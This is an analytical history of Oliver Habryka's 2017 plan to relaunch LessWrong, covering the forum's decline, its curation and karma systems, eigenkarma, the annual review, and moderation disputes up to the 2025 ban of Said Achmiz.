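# Oliver Habryka's 2017 plan for LessWrong 2.0 and how its results have been judged

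## Why LessWrong declined and what the relaunch was meant to fix

LessWrong is an online forum and group blog about how to reason well. Its members also discuss subjects they think need better reasoning, above all the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The site grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog launched in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. According to the EA Forum's short history of LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded it in early March 2009 and stocked it with his Overcoming Bias essays, ordered into collections that became known as the Sequences. The blogger Scott Alexander joined soon afterwards. *Rat Traps*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* about the style of writing that came out of these blogs, credits the genre with an outsized influence in Silicon Valley.

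LessWrong thrived for only a few years. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction and Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Other prominent writers had gone to work at organisations close to the community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Posting slowed, and those who remained had fewer reasons to stay.

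In September 2017 Oliver Habryka published "LW 2.0 Strategic Overview", a plan for rebuilding the forum. By then he had been the main person on the project for four months, mostly writing code. Ben Pace ran it with him, Raymond Arnold did part-time web development, and Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, helped part-time from MIRI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes the use of evidence to do the most good, gave $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, who had also helped with the site's architecture, gave $10,000. CFAR provided the legal home. The funders and builders all wanted the forum back, which may have influenced how they described its problems.

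### Salamon's case for a single conversation

Habryka took much of his purpose from Anna Salamon's *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016). Salamon, who had left regular blogging to run CFAR, believed that humanity might well not survive and that its chances depended on exceptionally good thinking. She proposed that the small community around LessWrong and effective altruism could supply some of that thinking. As evidence, she noted that AI risk had become a fairly respectable concern, which she credited largely to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and people near them.

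Salamon argued that members have to think cumulatively, each building on what others have worked out. This works better in a single conversation, where people answer each other, share a vocabulary and cannot simply ignore someone who has pointed out their mistake. Such a conversation works better if there is a set of posts that everyone can be assumed to have read. LessWrong had once provided that set, but by 2016, in her account, nothing did. Good writing still appeared, but five members meeting in a room could no longer count on having read the same things. Because most of the benefit of a common forum goes to people other than the writer, she also asked readers to treat posting there as a kind of civic duty.

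The weak step in the argument is the move from a shared conversation to a shared site. Academic fields accumulate knowledge across many journals because citation, textbooks and common training connect the work. Salamon claimed only that a single conversation is "pretty helpful". A commenter, Alexandros, raised a similar objection. He argued that strong writers like their independence, and that a forum that asked them to publish on its own pages had lost Hanson on the first day. He wanted an aggregator that linked to writing hosted anywhere and kept the discussion in one place. Another blogger saw a trade-off in which gathering outside writing more loosely brings in more of it but makes the forum's standards less consistent.

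These replies show that posts can be hosted in one place and discussed in another, but they do less to refute the claim that discussion needs a centre. The community had been scattered over blogs, Tumblr and Facebook for about three years, and its members reported that no common reading list had formed. Nobody seems to have measured this, but their testimony supports Salamon's view. The team eventually compromised. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), an announcement that preceded Habryka's overview, described a feed that would automatically copy a trusted blogger's new posts to LessWrong, in full text if the author agreed. Writers could keep their own blogs and still have the argument happen in a common place.

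Salamon's appeal on its own had little effect. Old regulars came back and were very active for a week or two, but by January 2017 one participant was wondering whether to try harder or change tactics.

### What had gone wrong

Alexandros had a longer list of complaints, starting with ownership. Yudkowsky had set the site's culture and then left, apparently keeping a veto, and ordinary users could not tell who owned or moderated the site. Alexandros also blamed the old code, a damaged brand, and the rule against discussing politics, which he said had helped drive Alexander away. He proposed a "benevolent dictator for life" who would have a simple plan and the support of the community's prominent writers. Open-source software projects half-jokingly give this title to a leader who has the final say. One participant noted that the community could give someone that power but could only hope they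 would use it benevolently. Salamon nominated Graves in the same thread, and several others seconded the nomination.

Scott Alexander's diagnosis, which he posted on Reddit and Habryka reproduced in the overview, had more to do with people than with management. It ran to eight points:

1. Yudkowsky could make decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy. When other people wrote about them, they were just unrelated topics.
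2. He could also stay between the boring and the crackpot. Most who tried fell to one side, and whatever they posted, somebody complained.
3. The subjects themselves attracted cranks, so that being seen on the site became embarrassing.
4. The community drifted into self-parody, with posts full of in-group jargon.
5. Its membership combined accomplished engineers with bright, isolated teenagers, and little appealed to both.
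6. The norm against politics was vague and weakly enforced, and one user manipulated the voting system to harass opponents.
7. The site had a "Main" section for serious posts and a "Discussion" section for casual ones. Writers lost the confidence to post in Main, which left it to people who did not know the norms.
8. The forum got a reputation as a bad place to post, good writers went elsewhere, and the newcomers who replaced them confirmed the reputation.

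Alexander warned that projects to revive the site kept trying to fix the vicious circles at the end of this list, the loss of reputation and the emptying of Main, while ignoring the first six points. He expected these projects to fail for that reason.

Alexandros thought the ban on politics was a mistake and cited the success of Slate Star Codex as proof. But Alexander, who ran Slate Star Codex, complained that nobody had enforced the ban properly. The LessWrong 2.0 team sided with Alexander. In its announcement, it continued to strongly discourage political topics on the grounds that they make a poor first lesson in rational debate.

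### Habryka's answer

Habryka attributed most of the specific faults to the lack of anyone with the mandate, resources and motivation to fix them. He argued that any online platform decays if left alone, so the question to ask about LessWrong was "why should it have succeeded?" He also criticized himself for putting off work on the forum for months because he vaguely expected Arbital, another discussion platform, to solve its problems, though Arbital had never really promised to. He considered the underlying problem solved because Graves had been accepted as leader, the project had funding and people were free to work on it.

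It is hard to test whether LessWrong declined because it lost its owner or because it lost its chief writer. Its founder filled both roles during the forum's best years, so both theories predict the same decline.

Habryka wrote that a forum that encourages newcomers to have opinions should expect some embarrassing posts, just as undergraduates asked how to reform their field will say naive things. He argued that people learn partly by having someone explain why their early ideas are bad, and that the forum should allow weak essays but stop showing them to everyone. His interviews with leading commenters suggested that a new member took three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often and six to eight months to feel comfortable posting often, which he thought reasonable.

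This deals fairly well with Alexander's complaints about cranks, self-parody and mixed company, which Habryka summarised as failures to separate good writing from bad and to moderate. It does less for Alexander's first complaint, because filtering can't make good posts on unrelated subjects feel like one inquiry. Habryka responded by naming writers he believed shared Yudkowsky's focus, including Salamon, Carl Shulman, Sarah Constantin and Alexander himself. He was relying on a group to do what one author had done, though several of them already had their own blogs or organisations to run.

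Habryka also argued that a new site must preserve the old LessWrong's strengths. At least some of the time, a person without credentials could contribute to real intellectual progress there. People tried to give their actual reasons for a belief, and they could offer personal observation alongside experiments without conforming to one discipline's method. Readers were knowledgeable, curious about fields outside their own and patient with long arguments. Posts stayed searchable, and most participants had read the same foundational essays. Habryka knew of no other place that combined all these qualities nearly as often.

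He then named three bottlenecks. Members could not build on each other's ideas, because good writing disappeared from view and almost nothing new became part of their shared reading. Readers had to get through too many weak posts to find the important ones. Moderation needed to become enjoyable for moderators and teach the people they corrected how to do better.

### Two objections from the comments

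A long-standing user, JenniferRM, thought the overview had missed a major cause of the decline. She believed the site was hurt most by the absence of people who were lazy, insightful, unusual and willing to argue with each other for fun. Much of the old site's best material, she thought, had been their exchanges in the comments, and often one of the two people arguing was someone whose comments regularly scored below zero. She gave the example of Tim Tyler, an early commenter she described as coherent and evidence-based, if perhaps socially insensitive.

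She tied this to Habryka's experiment with a score that would weight votes by how much trusted users trust the voter. Such a score is the leading eigenvector of the table of who votes for whom, meaning the strongest single pattern of approval in the community. She guessed that Tyler would rank low on it and high on the second or third pattern, where a dissenting minority shows up. She expected new ideas to come mostly from people like him, and she feared that a site built to reward the first pattern would hide or expel them. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, sunwillrise later made a related complaint, that comment sections on the relaunched site had stopped "spawning long and fruitful conversations". That is one user's impression, and the change could be due to the site's design or to the wider retreat from long online debates that JenniferRM also described.

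Richard Batty asked whether the team had interviewed people outside the community whose knowledge it needed, such as psychologists, national security staff, senior political advisers or synthetic biologists. He found the subculture off-putting and suggested fewer references to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, established academic terms where they existed, and a less whimsical name than "Sunshine Regiment" for the moderators. Habryka answered that online communities fail far more often because they are dull than because they are strange, that the most popular forums have strong cultures of their own, and that some of LessWrong's oddness came from deliberate experiments with how to hold discussions.

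Batty replied that this addressed his lesser point. He wanted the site to select people for what they could contribute, and feared it would select them for liking the same jokes. Another commenter, Nancy Lebovitz, told him he was proposing to destroy something useful for a community that might never form, and he conceded that there was a good case for focusing narrowly on people already there. Batty's position was stronger on the evidence, though, because the people Habryka described interviewing were authors in the community and its top commenters, whom the culture had plainly not driven off.

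### New code and a vote

The old forum ran on a copy of Reddit's code from about 2009, and almost every developer who tried to contribute gave up. One volunteer who knew the programming language well tried to add a list, for moderators, of who had voted on a comment. After four to six hours, the volunteer still did not understand the code well enough to write the feature, estimated that it would take another ten to fifteen hours, and stopped. The team rebuilt the site from scratch with current web tools. Habryka wrote that he could now add support for link posts in an afternoon, while under the old arrangement it would have taken three weeks to get permissions and a new contractor. The new system also let outsiders build their own front ends to the same content. One of these, GreaterWrong, soon attracted readers who disliked the official design.

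The team promised that old members with at least 1,000 karma (the score earned from votes on posts and comments) would decide by vote whether the new site took over the lesswrong.com address. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) called this an "escape valve" in case the direction was wrong. The vote came in March 2018. In *Leaving beta* (2018), Graves wrote that a majority against would stop the move, but that the old site would then probably become a frozen archive. He added that regulars already felt the forum was an "abandoned ghost town", and that Trike Apps, the company that hosted it, was struggling to apply security updates and wanted to be rid of it.

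*LW Migration Announcement* (2018) reported that 102 of 376 eligible users voted to migrate and 15 to archive, which put migration at 87 per cent of the votes cast on a turnout of 31 per cent. The vote showed clear support for keeping LessWrong alive but much weaker support for the new design, since the ballot did not let anyone choose one without the other. In the comments on *Leaving beta*, one voter who considered the comment editor seriously broken asked why there was no option to migrate later, and left both boxes blank. Another disliked the new site but voted for it because the conversation had already moved there. A third arrived a few hours after the first week and found the poll closed.

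The new site took over the address on 22 March 2018, with the old posts imported and old links redirected. CEA, the charity that had provided most of the starting money for the relaunch, soon became the code's second user. It had taken over the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, whose software was nearing the end of its life. CEA said in *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* that it would rebuild the forum on LessWrong's new codebase.

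## Common knowledge and curation

Habryka thought the biggest of his three bottlenecks was the first, that members could not build on each other's ideas. He compared Facebook, where he had seen many of the community's good discussions, with physics. On Facebook he could read an excellent exchange and forget it within a week. Even if he remembered it, he had no title to mention to a friend and no easy way to link to it. He wrote that the community could not build on its best ideas of the past five years because nobody knew what they were.

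Physicists publish new ideas in journals. The ideas that prove important and true go into textbooks, and some of the students who learn from those textbooks write the next papers. LessWrong had a few collections that served as textbooks, mainly Yudkowsky's Sequences, but someone who wrote a good post had no reason to expect it to be added to one. Habryka compared this to physics with no journals, no textbook publishers and one textbook about ten years old.

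Habryka called what was missing "common knowledge", meaning ideas that members can assume others have read and so can use in an argument without explaining them again. Game theorists use the term more strictly, for something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. Even in Habryka's looser sense, common knowledge requires more than a wide readership, because writers also have to know that their readers have read the material. The new site addressed this by tracking how much of each collection a member had read, including on the old site, and letting anyone who finished one display a small badge next to their username.

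### Building a canon

The new front page displayed three works most prominently: *Rationality: A-Z*, the book version of the Sequences; *The Codex*, a selection of Alexander's essays; and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Habryka expected the list to change and thought a collection of newer ideas would probably replace the novel. Any user could compile a sequence from their own posts or other people's, and other users could vote and comment on it. The most popular sequences would get prominent places on the site. Habryka wanted some people to specialise in writing and others in selecting, as happens in science.

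A canon can also preserve mistakes, because newcomers learn it before they can judge it and later vote on what should join it. Habryka's answer was that anyone who made a strong enough case against part of the canon should be able to replace or change it. He did not say who would decide when a case was strong enough, and none of the features he listed provided a way to do it. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* came closest to describing a safeguard. The team wanted newcomers to see the objections alongside the essays, because it thought that books like *Rationality: A-Z* lost something important by leaving out the discussion. That helps a careful reader notice an error but doesn't remove it from the canon. In physics, an experiment can also contradict a popular textbook, but much of LessWrong's canon is advice about how to think, which is harder to test.

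By 2019 the team had built much of the reading system. Ruby, a team member, described buttons for moving through a sequence, front-page prompts to continue one, and a system that recommended posts from an archive of more than 23,000. Ruby did not mention the badges, but did suggest a peer review process for the site and a "textbook" with exercises, both of which would have made the site more like physics as Habryka described it.

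Ruby's traffic figures suggest that few visitors started reading the canon. The site had more than 100,000 visitors a month. Many came from irrelevant searches, but over 25,000 came directly to the site. The opening posts of *Rationality: A-Z* got between several hundred and a thousand views a month. Long-standing members had presumably read them already, so the figures are better evidence about newcomers than about the community as a whole.

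One organiser of LessWrong meetups later guessed that people at effective altruism meetups were more likely to have read Yudkowsky's essay "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" than people at LessWrong meetups. He had heard that effective altruist student groups work through a shared handbook about once a year, which includes several of the Sequences. This is only a guess, but a plausible one. He wanted LessWrong groups to have a much shorter document, with perhaps five things every member should know. Members of a group that reads something together know who has read it, which they can't learn from a list on a front page.

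### From personal page to front page

Habryka planned to address the second bottleneck, the number of weak posts, by having each new post appear at first only on its author's page, which would work like a personal blog. Subscribers to the author would also see it on their front pages, either immediately or once it reached a karma score they had chosen. An author with enough karma could promote the post to the main front page; otherwise, a moderator could promote it with the author's permission. A formula adapted from the technology forum Hacker News would rank front-page posts by karma and age, so that even popular posts would sink over time. Moderators and editors would also choose about three posts a week that seemed most worth turning into common knowledge, and readers could get these by email.

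Under this plan, a beginner's weak essay would reach only people who followed the beginner or looked through everything new. If one of those readers had high karma and liked the essay, they could bring it to more people. Habryka wanted many more users to be able to do this than had been able to move posts into the old Main section.

Some of this took until 2019. In *LW Team Updates November 2019 Subscriptions and More* (2019), the team announced "at long last" a complete overhaul of subscriptions, which let readers follow particular users, posts, comments or events and choose how often to get an email. Several authors, including Yudkowsky, had asked in 2017 for somewhere to put thoughts about as long as a Facebook post, but Habryka was unsure how to provide it. Users started writing short posts anyway, and the team added a Shortform feature in 2019.

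### How much a vote counts

All of these steps depended on karma, and Habryka changed how it worked. He reasoned that people who regularly produce insights are better at recognising them, so their votes should count for more. At first a vote's weight was the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's total karma, so each extra point of weight required five times as much karma. A vote was worth 1 from a user with 5 karma, 3 from a user with 125, and 5 from a user with 3,125.

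Total karma also depends on how much someone writes. A person who posts a thousand comments that earn three points each ends up with almost the highest of these weights, while the author of a single post that earns 125 points has to make do with 3. One commenter on *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* objected that karma "screens more for quantity than quality", and another participant suggested this formula:

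K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here U and D are a user's upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how many times people have read them. If someone writes twice as much at the same quality and gets twice the votes and reads, the score rises by only 23 per cent. Others pointed out that dividing by reads would penalise an article for attracting a large audience. One reader defended the reward for quantity because it makes fake accounts harder to build up.

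The team kept total karma as the basis but changed the votes. During the beta, a user had asked for a way to mark a post as exceptionally good, with an extra click so that people would not do it all the time. Habryka was considering something similar, based on Facebook's "like" button and the further reactions behind it, with labels such as "needs clarification". In 2018 the team introduced a simpler version without the labels, in which users could cast either a normal vote or a strong one. The weights that jimrandomh and others later listed on the site compare with the original formula as follows:

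| Voter's karma | 2017 formula | Later normal vote | Later strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 125 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3,125 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 7.2 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 8.2 | 2 | 16 |

The later system weights everyday votes much more equally than the original, but its strong votes give the most established users about twice the weight they would have had in 2017. This extra weight may discourage some of them from voting. One member whose strong vote counted for 10 complained that such a large jump in a score made it fairly easy to tell who had voted. Two others with the same weight said this had never bothered them.

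### Trust that depends on trust

The trust-weighted score that had worried JenniferRM is called eigenkarma, and Habryka took the idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Its definition is circular, because a user's weight depends on the weight of their endorsers, but it can be written as a set of equations.

Suppose that A endorses only B, that B divides an endorsement equally between A and C, and that C endorses only A. Each user passes on their full weight, so:

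- a = b/2 + c
- b = a
- c = b/2

If the weights add up to 1, the only solution is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. B has one endorser and A has two, but they have equal weight because all of A's weight goes to B.

If someone creates two fake accounts, D and E, that endorse only each other, this adds the equations d = e and e = d. These hold for any two equal numbers, so the endorsements alone no longer determine a single solution. The fakes could have no weight, which leaves the original solution unchanged. They could equally have 0.25 each, with 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, or they could have all the weight between them.

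PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, deals with this by giving every page a small share of weight to start with. Suppose the five accounts split 15 per cent of the total equally and the other 85 per cent flows through endorsements. The calculation then has a single solution, but D and E get 0.2 each. Two accounts that no real user trusts would have 40 per cent of the influence, and their creator could get more by making more accounts.

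A commenter on Habryka's overview proposed that trust start from a few accounts that the site's operators would name. If A is the only named account and gets the whole 15 per cent, then D can have only 85 per cent of E's weight and E only 85 per cent of D's, which is possible only if both weights are zero. A, B and C end up with about 0.45, 0.38 and 0.16. The commenter expected people to find this unfair and advised the team not to aim for fairness, because anyone can manipulate a system that treats every account equally by making a lot of accounts. But all influence then starts with the people the operators choose, which makes JenniferRM's fear for unpopular dissenters harder to dismiss. The method also fails if a trusted user endorses a fake account by mistake.

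Another critic predicted that eigenkarma would fail because communities are excellent at collusion. When someone cited Google's success with PageRank, he replied that Google keeps its formula secret and employs people to hunt for manipulation. The reply was that LessWrong could adjust its formula too and had far fewer attackers. Apart from one persistent user, the old site had seen little collusion, and moderators could deal with him if they had better tools. If so, the forum had little need for eigenkarma as a defence against trolls, the use the team had first given for it.

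LessWrong does not appear to have adopted it. The weights in the table depend only on total karma. Finkelbaum, a commenter on the EA Forum, later looked for the experiment's outcome and found nothing. A separate project called EigenKarma let a forum calculate trust from its founder's point of view, much as the commenter had suggested. Someone who had hoped to improve EigenKarma later called it "basically abandoned".

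### The annual review

The team's main later attempt to create a canon was an annual review, in which users look back at posts a year or more after publication. According to *Postmortems & Retrospectives*, an index on the site, voting on the posts of 2018 began in January 2020, and the review of 2019 opened that December. Users first write reviews, in which they are prompted to say what a post added to the conversation and how it affected their thinking and actions, and then they vote. In their reviews of 2024's posts, users mentioned giving a post 1, 4 or 9 points, or voting against it. The aim is to find the year's top 50 posts and its lasting intellectual contributions.

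The delay lets reviewers report things that a karma score can't show. One reviewer still used an idea from a post every week. Another admired a post but said it had probably had little effect on them the first time. An author called his own post badly written and said it had deserved the pushback it got. A reviewer who works on human egg and sperm cells confirmed most of the biology in a post about enhancement but said one of its claims had been premature. This is the closest LessWrong has come to the correction Habryka wanted, although a review appears alongside a post and does not change it.

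The review depends on a small amount of volunteer work. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's "Luck Based Medicine" has 495 points and 121 comments but only three reviews, and many posts in the index have one or none. The votes are also not independent of the original karma. One reviewer found a post's main technique extremely obvious and would not normally have voted on the post, but voted for it partly because it already had 241 upvotes.

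Users also disagree about what the review is for. One argued that posts about the community's own institutions were a poor fit because they did not try to teach general lessons. The review's creator answered that he had deliberately left it open-ended, and that people could learn something of lasting value from posts that were not meant to be timeless. The review would produce something more like a textbook under the first view and more like a history of the community under the second.

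The site now also forecasts which posts will win the review. In a late 2025 fundraising post for Lightcone Infrastructure, which the LessWrong team became in 2021, Habryka recommended the predicted winners of the 2025 review as a sample of the year's work. A forecast helps readers choose what to read now, but it lacks the hindsight that made the review different from karma.

### Three months of pursuing karma

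In the third quarter of 2019 the team tried making the growth of a single metric its only goal. Ruby explained in *Team Update: Why we spent Q3 optimizing for karma* (2019) that nobody had found a measure of intellectual progress that would stay reliable once people tried to maximise it, but three months seemed short enough to risk an imperfect one. The team considered more than fifty metrics, including the number of people reading the Sequences, and chose a modified form of karma. Downvotes counted four times as much as upvotes, so the team had no reason to encourage angry arguments. To favour outstanding posts, the team also raised each item's score to the power of 1.2, so one post with 100 karma counted for 251, more than the 190 from four posts with 25 each. The team promised to undo anything that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer it trusted, considered harmful.

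The team aimed for growth of 7 per cent a week, a target the investor Paul Graham recommends to start-ups, and managed about 2 per cent. The quarter's total was 71,000, up from 51,000 the quarter before. Shortform contributed 5,500, and a day of writing by AI alignment researchers contributed 3,000. Posts by authors the team had personally encouraged brought in at least 2,700. Two posts about Petrov Day, when the site commemorates a Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be false, earned 2,400 with their comments. That was eight times the 300 earned by the first five instalments of the team's serialisation of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*, a founding text of the scientific method. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many people joined in, and is a poor guide to the timeless writing Habryka had wanted.

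A commenter with start-up experience called the exercise "kinda pointless" without A/B tests, in which a site shows a change to some users and compares them with the rest. He thought the charts looked like a typical quarter's growth and the projects looked like things the team would have done anyway. Ruby had already admitted this about the projects. Habryka replied that a social feature such as Shortform doesn't work if only half the users have it. The commenter answered that he would test many small details, such as the wording of a button, and that he had seen changes that small raise a metric by 25 or 50 per cent. But he agreed that pushing hard on a simple number was generally a bad way to run LessWrong, and that the tests would be valuable for what the team learned.

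Ruby concluded that growth was hard to get and therefore unlikely to overwhelm the site's culture before anyone could react. Some on the team had worried that it might, and that the site might drift towards what Ruby called "insight porn", writing that feels profound but adds little. The team then went back to goals it could not easily measure.

### The feed, Inkhaven and what a score shows

By 2025 new submissions to LessWrong had more than tripled, though many were AI-written posts that broke the site's rules. Habryka was reading the site for about two hours a day, and the front page's list of recent comments still did not show him what he wanted. The team replaced the list with a feed that picks items for each reader from both new material and the archive. In the fundraising post he said he was not fully satisfied with the feed, because it showed him too many old posts and too little current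 discussion. This was almost the opposite of his 2017 complaint that good writing vanished after a week. He still thought the feed was much better than the old list.

The same post gives figures for Inkhaven, a residency in November 2025 at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley. Forty-one writers paid to attend and had to publish something every day. Habryka reported that they wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, which he misdated to November 2026. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and made up 11 of the top 20. He concluded that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as another to reach the top 20, but by his figures it was about three times as likely, since 5.2 per cent of Inkhaven posts did so and 1.7 per cent of other posts.

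Habryka took the karma as evidence that the Inkhaven posts were better on average. He was raising about $2 million at the time and had an interest in the programme's success, but the karma does show that daily deadlines did not produce many posts that nobody wanted. It can't show that the residency improved anyone's writing, because the participants were keen enough to pay for a month of blogging and some may have brought readers with them.

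Habryka also quoted a user who was delighted with Inkhaven and thought the site had become livelier. The user had found the top-scoring posts of September 2025 "extremely uninteresting and uninspired" as a group and thought they catered to the lowest common denominator among LessWrong readers. If that is right, high karma is weak evidence of quality in November too.

Part of the difficulty is that voters mean different things by their votes. The site asks people to vote up what they want to see more of, but someone who had interviewed users guessed that between 30 and 60 per cent of them vote to move a post towards the score they think it deserves. Two posts can then end up with the same score even if one impressed far more people. In 2017 a critic made the more basic objection that voters rewarded "LW folk wisdom" on subjects he knew something about. Others answered that if a forum is worth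 reading at all, its members' opinions must be some guide to what is good. Both can be true, depending on whether the voters know the subject. LessWrong later let readers vote on agreement separately from karma, so they can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

Similar doubts have come up on the EA Forum, which runs on the same software. Lizka and Ben, who worked on it, wrote that fairly random factors affect a post's karma, even among posts on the same topic. They considered renaming the "Top" sorting option to make clearer what karma measures. Nathan Young found a correlation of 0.47 between posts' karma there, adjusted for inflation over the years, and their ranking in a retrospective vote on the best of the decade. Karma therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the vote rankings. Even that may overstate the relationship, because the voters could see the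 karma.

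## Moderation as planned and as practised

In Scott Alexander's account of the old LessWrong's decline, one user voted down people who disliked his politics, using extra accounts known as sockpuppets. The moderators had only Reddit's old tools and could do little about him. Habryka wrote that trolls and sockpuppets were the most common basic complaint about the site.

His third bottleneck, the need for moderation that was enjoyable and instructive, went well beyond trolls.

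### Tools and volunteers

Habryka and Raymond Arnold were building three tools against fake accounts. The tools would let a moderator cancel all of a user's votes, past and future, see who had upvoted a post, and see the IP address an account connected from. Cancelling votes repairs the damage done by fake accounts, and the other two tools help to show that several accounts belong to one person, although flatmates can share an address and a determined troll can change his. Against spam, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* proposed letting any user above a certain karma flag a post, which would hide it from everyone except moderators. The moderators would delete real spam and take the flagging power away from anyone who misused it.

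The team planned for the Sunshine Regiment, a fairly large group of trusted users with limited moderation powers, to handle ordinary quarrels. Members would be able to hide comments, temporarily suspend threads, promote good writing and post reminders in a distinct font. Suspending a thread would give both sides time to cool down and the moderators time to think. The old site had relied on a few moderators with crude tools, which tended to end in burnout and backlash, whereas a larger group could share the tiring decisions.

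It doesn't seem to have worked out that way. Later accounts of the site's moderation say that a small staff did the work and Habryka had the final say. He had also not made moderating fun. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to change the behaviour of one commenter, Said Achmiz, who had also helped to build GreaterWrong, the alternative front end. In his fundraising post for Lightcone Infrastructure that December, Habryka wrote that much on the site filled him with "recurring despair and frustration".

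The defences against fake voting seem to have worked better. According to Habryka, even administrators now look at who voted only when investigating mass downvoting, sockpuppets or similar abuse. The disputes that took up most of the moderators' time involved well-known members who mostly obeyed explicit rules.

### Authors as moderators

The team also wanted trusted authors to moderate the comments on their own posts. If authors could set their own rules, different moderation styles would compete on the same site. Arnold, posting as Raemon, called this a "public archipelago" in *Meta-tations on Moderation* (2018).

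Habryka announced the tools on 18 February 2018, according to *LW Moderation*, the site's index of posts on the subject. Authors could ban particular users from their posts, delete comments without leaving a trace, and choose a label for their style of moderation, such as "Easy Going" or "Reign of Terror". One commenter noticed that the karma thresholds let Yudkowsky use these powers on his most prominent posts while excluding almost everyone else. Habryka confirmed that Yudkowsky had asked for traceless deletion and would republish his writing on the site only if he could delete comments. But Habryka said he had already wanted authors to moderate before he and Yudkowsky discussed it. He also thought traceless deletion would be useful against spammers and repeat offenders, such as the old site's vote manipulator, who had left more than 100 comments on one blogger's post.

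Achmiz called invisible deletion unusually dangerous and asked for a public log of every moderation action. Habryka hadn't considered a log and liked the idea. The site now has a public moderation page, which shows the posts moderators reject.

A log does not solve every problem with author moderation. Suppose an author claims that a diet cures depression and forbids any discussion of clinical trials under the post. The comments may be friendly and useful, but nobody can use them to challenge the main claim, so readers can't tell whether it survived criticism or never faced any.

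The team's usual answer is that critics can write their own posts, which get more attention than a reply deep in a thread. This helps regular readers, but someone who finds the diet post through a search may never see the rebuttal. In 2025 Wei Dai, a long-standing member, argued that authors decide whom to ban when they are most likely to be biased. He proposed letting them mute a critic instead, with a mark to show other readers that the author could not see the comment. Members of the team replied that conversations become confusing when one participant can't see another, and that authors would feel the mark as a badge of shame and avoid the feature. They also said they would step in if an author started banning people wildly. That protects commenters from the worst abuse, but it would probably not help with the diet post, whose author has a rule and applies it consistently.

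The problem is more serious when a post proposes rules for the whole site. In 2023 the writer Duncan Sabien published a guide to the basics of rationalist discussion while blocking Zack Davis, another long-standing member. He followed it with an essay that Arnold considered a thinly veiled attack on Achmiz, who could not reply to it. Arnold still supported letting authors ban users from their posts, because he thought the site had to be fun for authors. But he leaned towards requiring that everyone be allowed to comment on posts that could shift the site's norms.

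### Politics and calls to action

The 2017 team kept the old rule against politics but considered opening a section for political debate to users with enough karma. New members would not see it, and votes there would count for less. The team also advised that writing intended mainly to rally people rather than explain something probably did not belong on LessWrong.

In practice, authors could put contentious writing on their personal pages, where the front page's standards did not apply. One author who was worried about the politics norm cleared a post with a moderator in advance by agreeing not to promote it to the front page.

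The advice about rallying people became harder to follow once AI was a public issue. By April 2023 LessWrong carried Yudkowsky's *Time* article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". A moderator could defend it as an explanation because it contained arguments as well as a demand, but a rule against calls to action restricts little if it allows this one.

### Higher standards for newcomers

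Yudkowsky's article also brought in people who wanted to tell the forum it was a doomsday cult. They were part of a larger wave of new users who cared about AI but not particularly about LessWrong's way of arguing. Arnold responded that April in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. New users would need some karma, probably 1 to 10 points, before they could vote, and their comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them.

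Arnold compared a first post to a university application essay. He advised newcomers to explain their main point in about three sentences and to avoid starting with fiction or a long manifesto. Posts about AI faced a higher standard because there were so many of them. Someone whose first attempt fell short might read for about 16 hours, spend another four thinking about one unanswered question, and then write up the result.

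In 2017 Habryka argued for letting beginners publish weak essays. By 2023 the moderators were rejecting some of these essays. They published their reasons, which served part of his aim of teaching people, but Arnold admitted that they could no longer discuss each rejection at length.

Arnold saw that this could protect the forum's opinions as well as its quality. He wrote that the team tried not to reject posts merely because it disagreed with them, and that good criticism of a common belief was one of the best ways to earn upvotes. One commenter wanted the policy to make clearer that newcomers could challenge basic assumptions, provided they did not repeat an argument the forum had already discussed for hundreds of hours.

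### The ban on Said Achmiz

On 22 August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz for three years. Moderators had first warned him about eight years earlier. In 2018 Ben Pace gave him an official warning for demanding a lot of explanation from authors without making a similar effort to understand them. In 2023, after a long conflict between Achmiz and Sabien, Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. In July 2025 an author banned Achmiz from his posts, and the argument that followed ran to about 61,000 words. That argument and three earlier threads totalled roughly 190,000 words.

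Habryka agreed that LessWrong was valuable partly because people there tore bad arguments apart. He also accepted that Achmiz helped keep it from becoming like LinkedIn, where people protect each other's reputations with empty praise. But he was more afraid of a culture of sneering, in which critics tear things down and authors quietly stop writing.

Habryka described a typical exchange in which Achmiz asks a short question that makes the author look negligent, the author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it as inadequate. When someone asks what standard he is applying, Achmiz says he is only discussing the subject and not judging anyone. Habryka estimated that a critical comment takes about five times as long to answer as to write, so a persistent critic can wear down almost any author, however good the post.

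Habryka did not think authors could simply ignore the questions. Achmiz had written in 2020 that an author who failed to answer a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant", and most readers did not know that the moderators disagreed. Habryka also suspected that only moderators and a small group with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments were still voting a few replies into these threads. Authors could then mistake the scores for the view of the whole site. He admitted he had not checked the votes and was not confident about this.

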